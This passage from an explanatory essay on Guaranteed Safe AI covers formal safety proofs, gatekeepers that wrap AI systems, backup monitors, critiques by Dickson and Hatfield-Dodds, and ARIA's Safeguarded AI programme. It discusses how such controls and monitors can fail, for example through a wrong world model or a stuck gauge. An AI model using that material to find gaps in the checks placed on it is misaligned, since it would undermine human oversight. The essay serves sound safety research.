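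They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world that accurate models can describe. This is their weakest reply, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI system might try.

Ammann gives a more practical answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is correct. The tank proof needs only an upper limit on how fast the water rises, so the model doesn't have to specify the actual speed. A separate monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup when they differ. For instance, if the water rose by 5 cm in a minute, the monitor could close the main valve. But a stuck gauge would give both the gatekeeper and the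 monitor wrong readings, so the monitor would need its own gauge.

This works best when people can find a limit that is both reliable and useful. Dickson doubts that this is possible for the most important threats, such as a newly designed virus. Predicting its effects precisely would mean simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers could barely simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues had a narrower aim, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They do give that example, which doesn't require simulating a body, but it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that nobody thought to list. They also suggest specifications that would limit how harmful a newly designed molecule could be, and Dickson's objection applies to those.

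Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a different problem in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which is that hand-written software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This problem is serious for Tegmark and Omohundro, who expect that most powerful proof-carrying systems will not be neural networks. It is less serious for a gatekeeper, because the AI system behind it can be a neural network that nobody understands.

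Like a proof in Lean, a safety proof depends on a sound checker, consistent axioms and the right formal statement. Kang and Kim point out that it also needs a model that matches the deployed system. In security that match needs constant attention, because attackers look for places where the model is wrong.

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas since 2024, in the programme that Dalrymple directed before Ammann. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund a team to develop specialised ones. The programme instead put more money into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids and water systems.

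The 2026 plan also drops the programme's earlier aim of building a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely. The new focus is on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a promising start because a program's code already has a precise meaning, so less of the model is guesswork. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

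Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. The programme also aims to produce planning tools for areas such as energy and transport, whose recommendations would be guaranteed relative to a formal model. For the flood barrier, such a tool could prove that the recommendation follows from a 2% chance of flooding and a 3% discount rate, but the town would still have to decide whether to accept those numbers.
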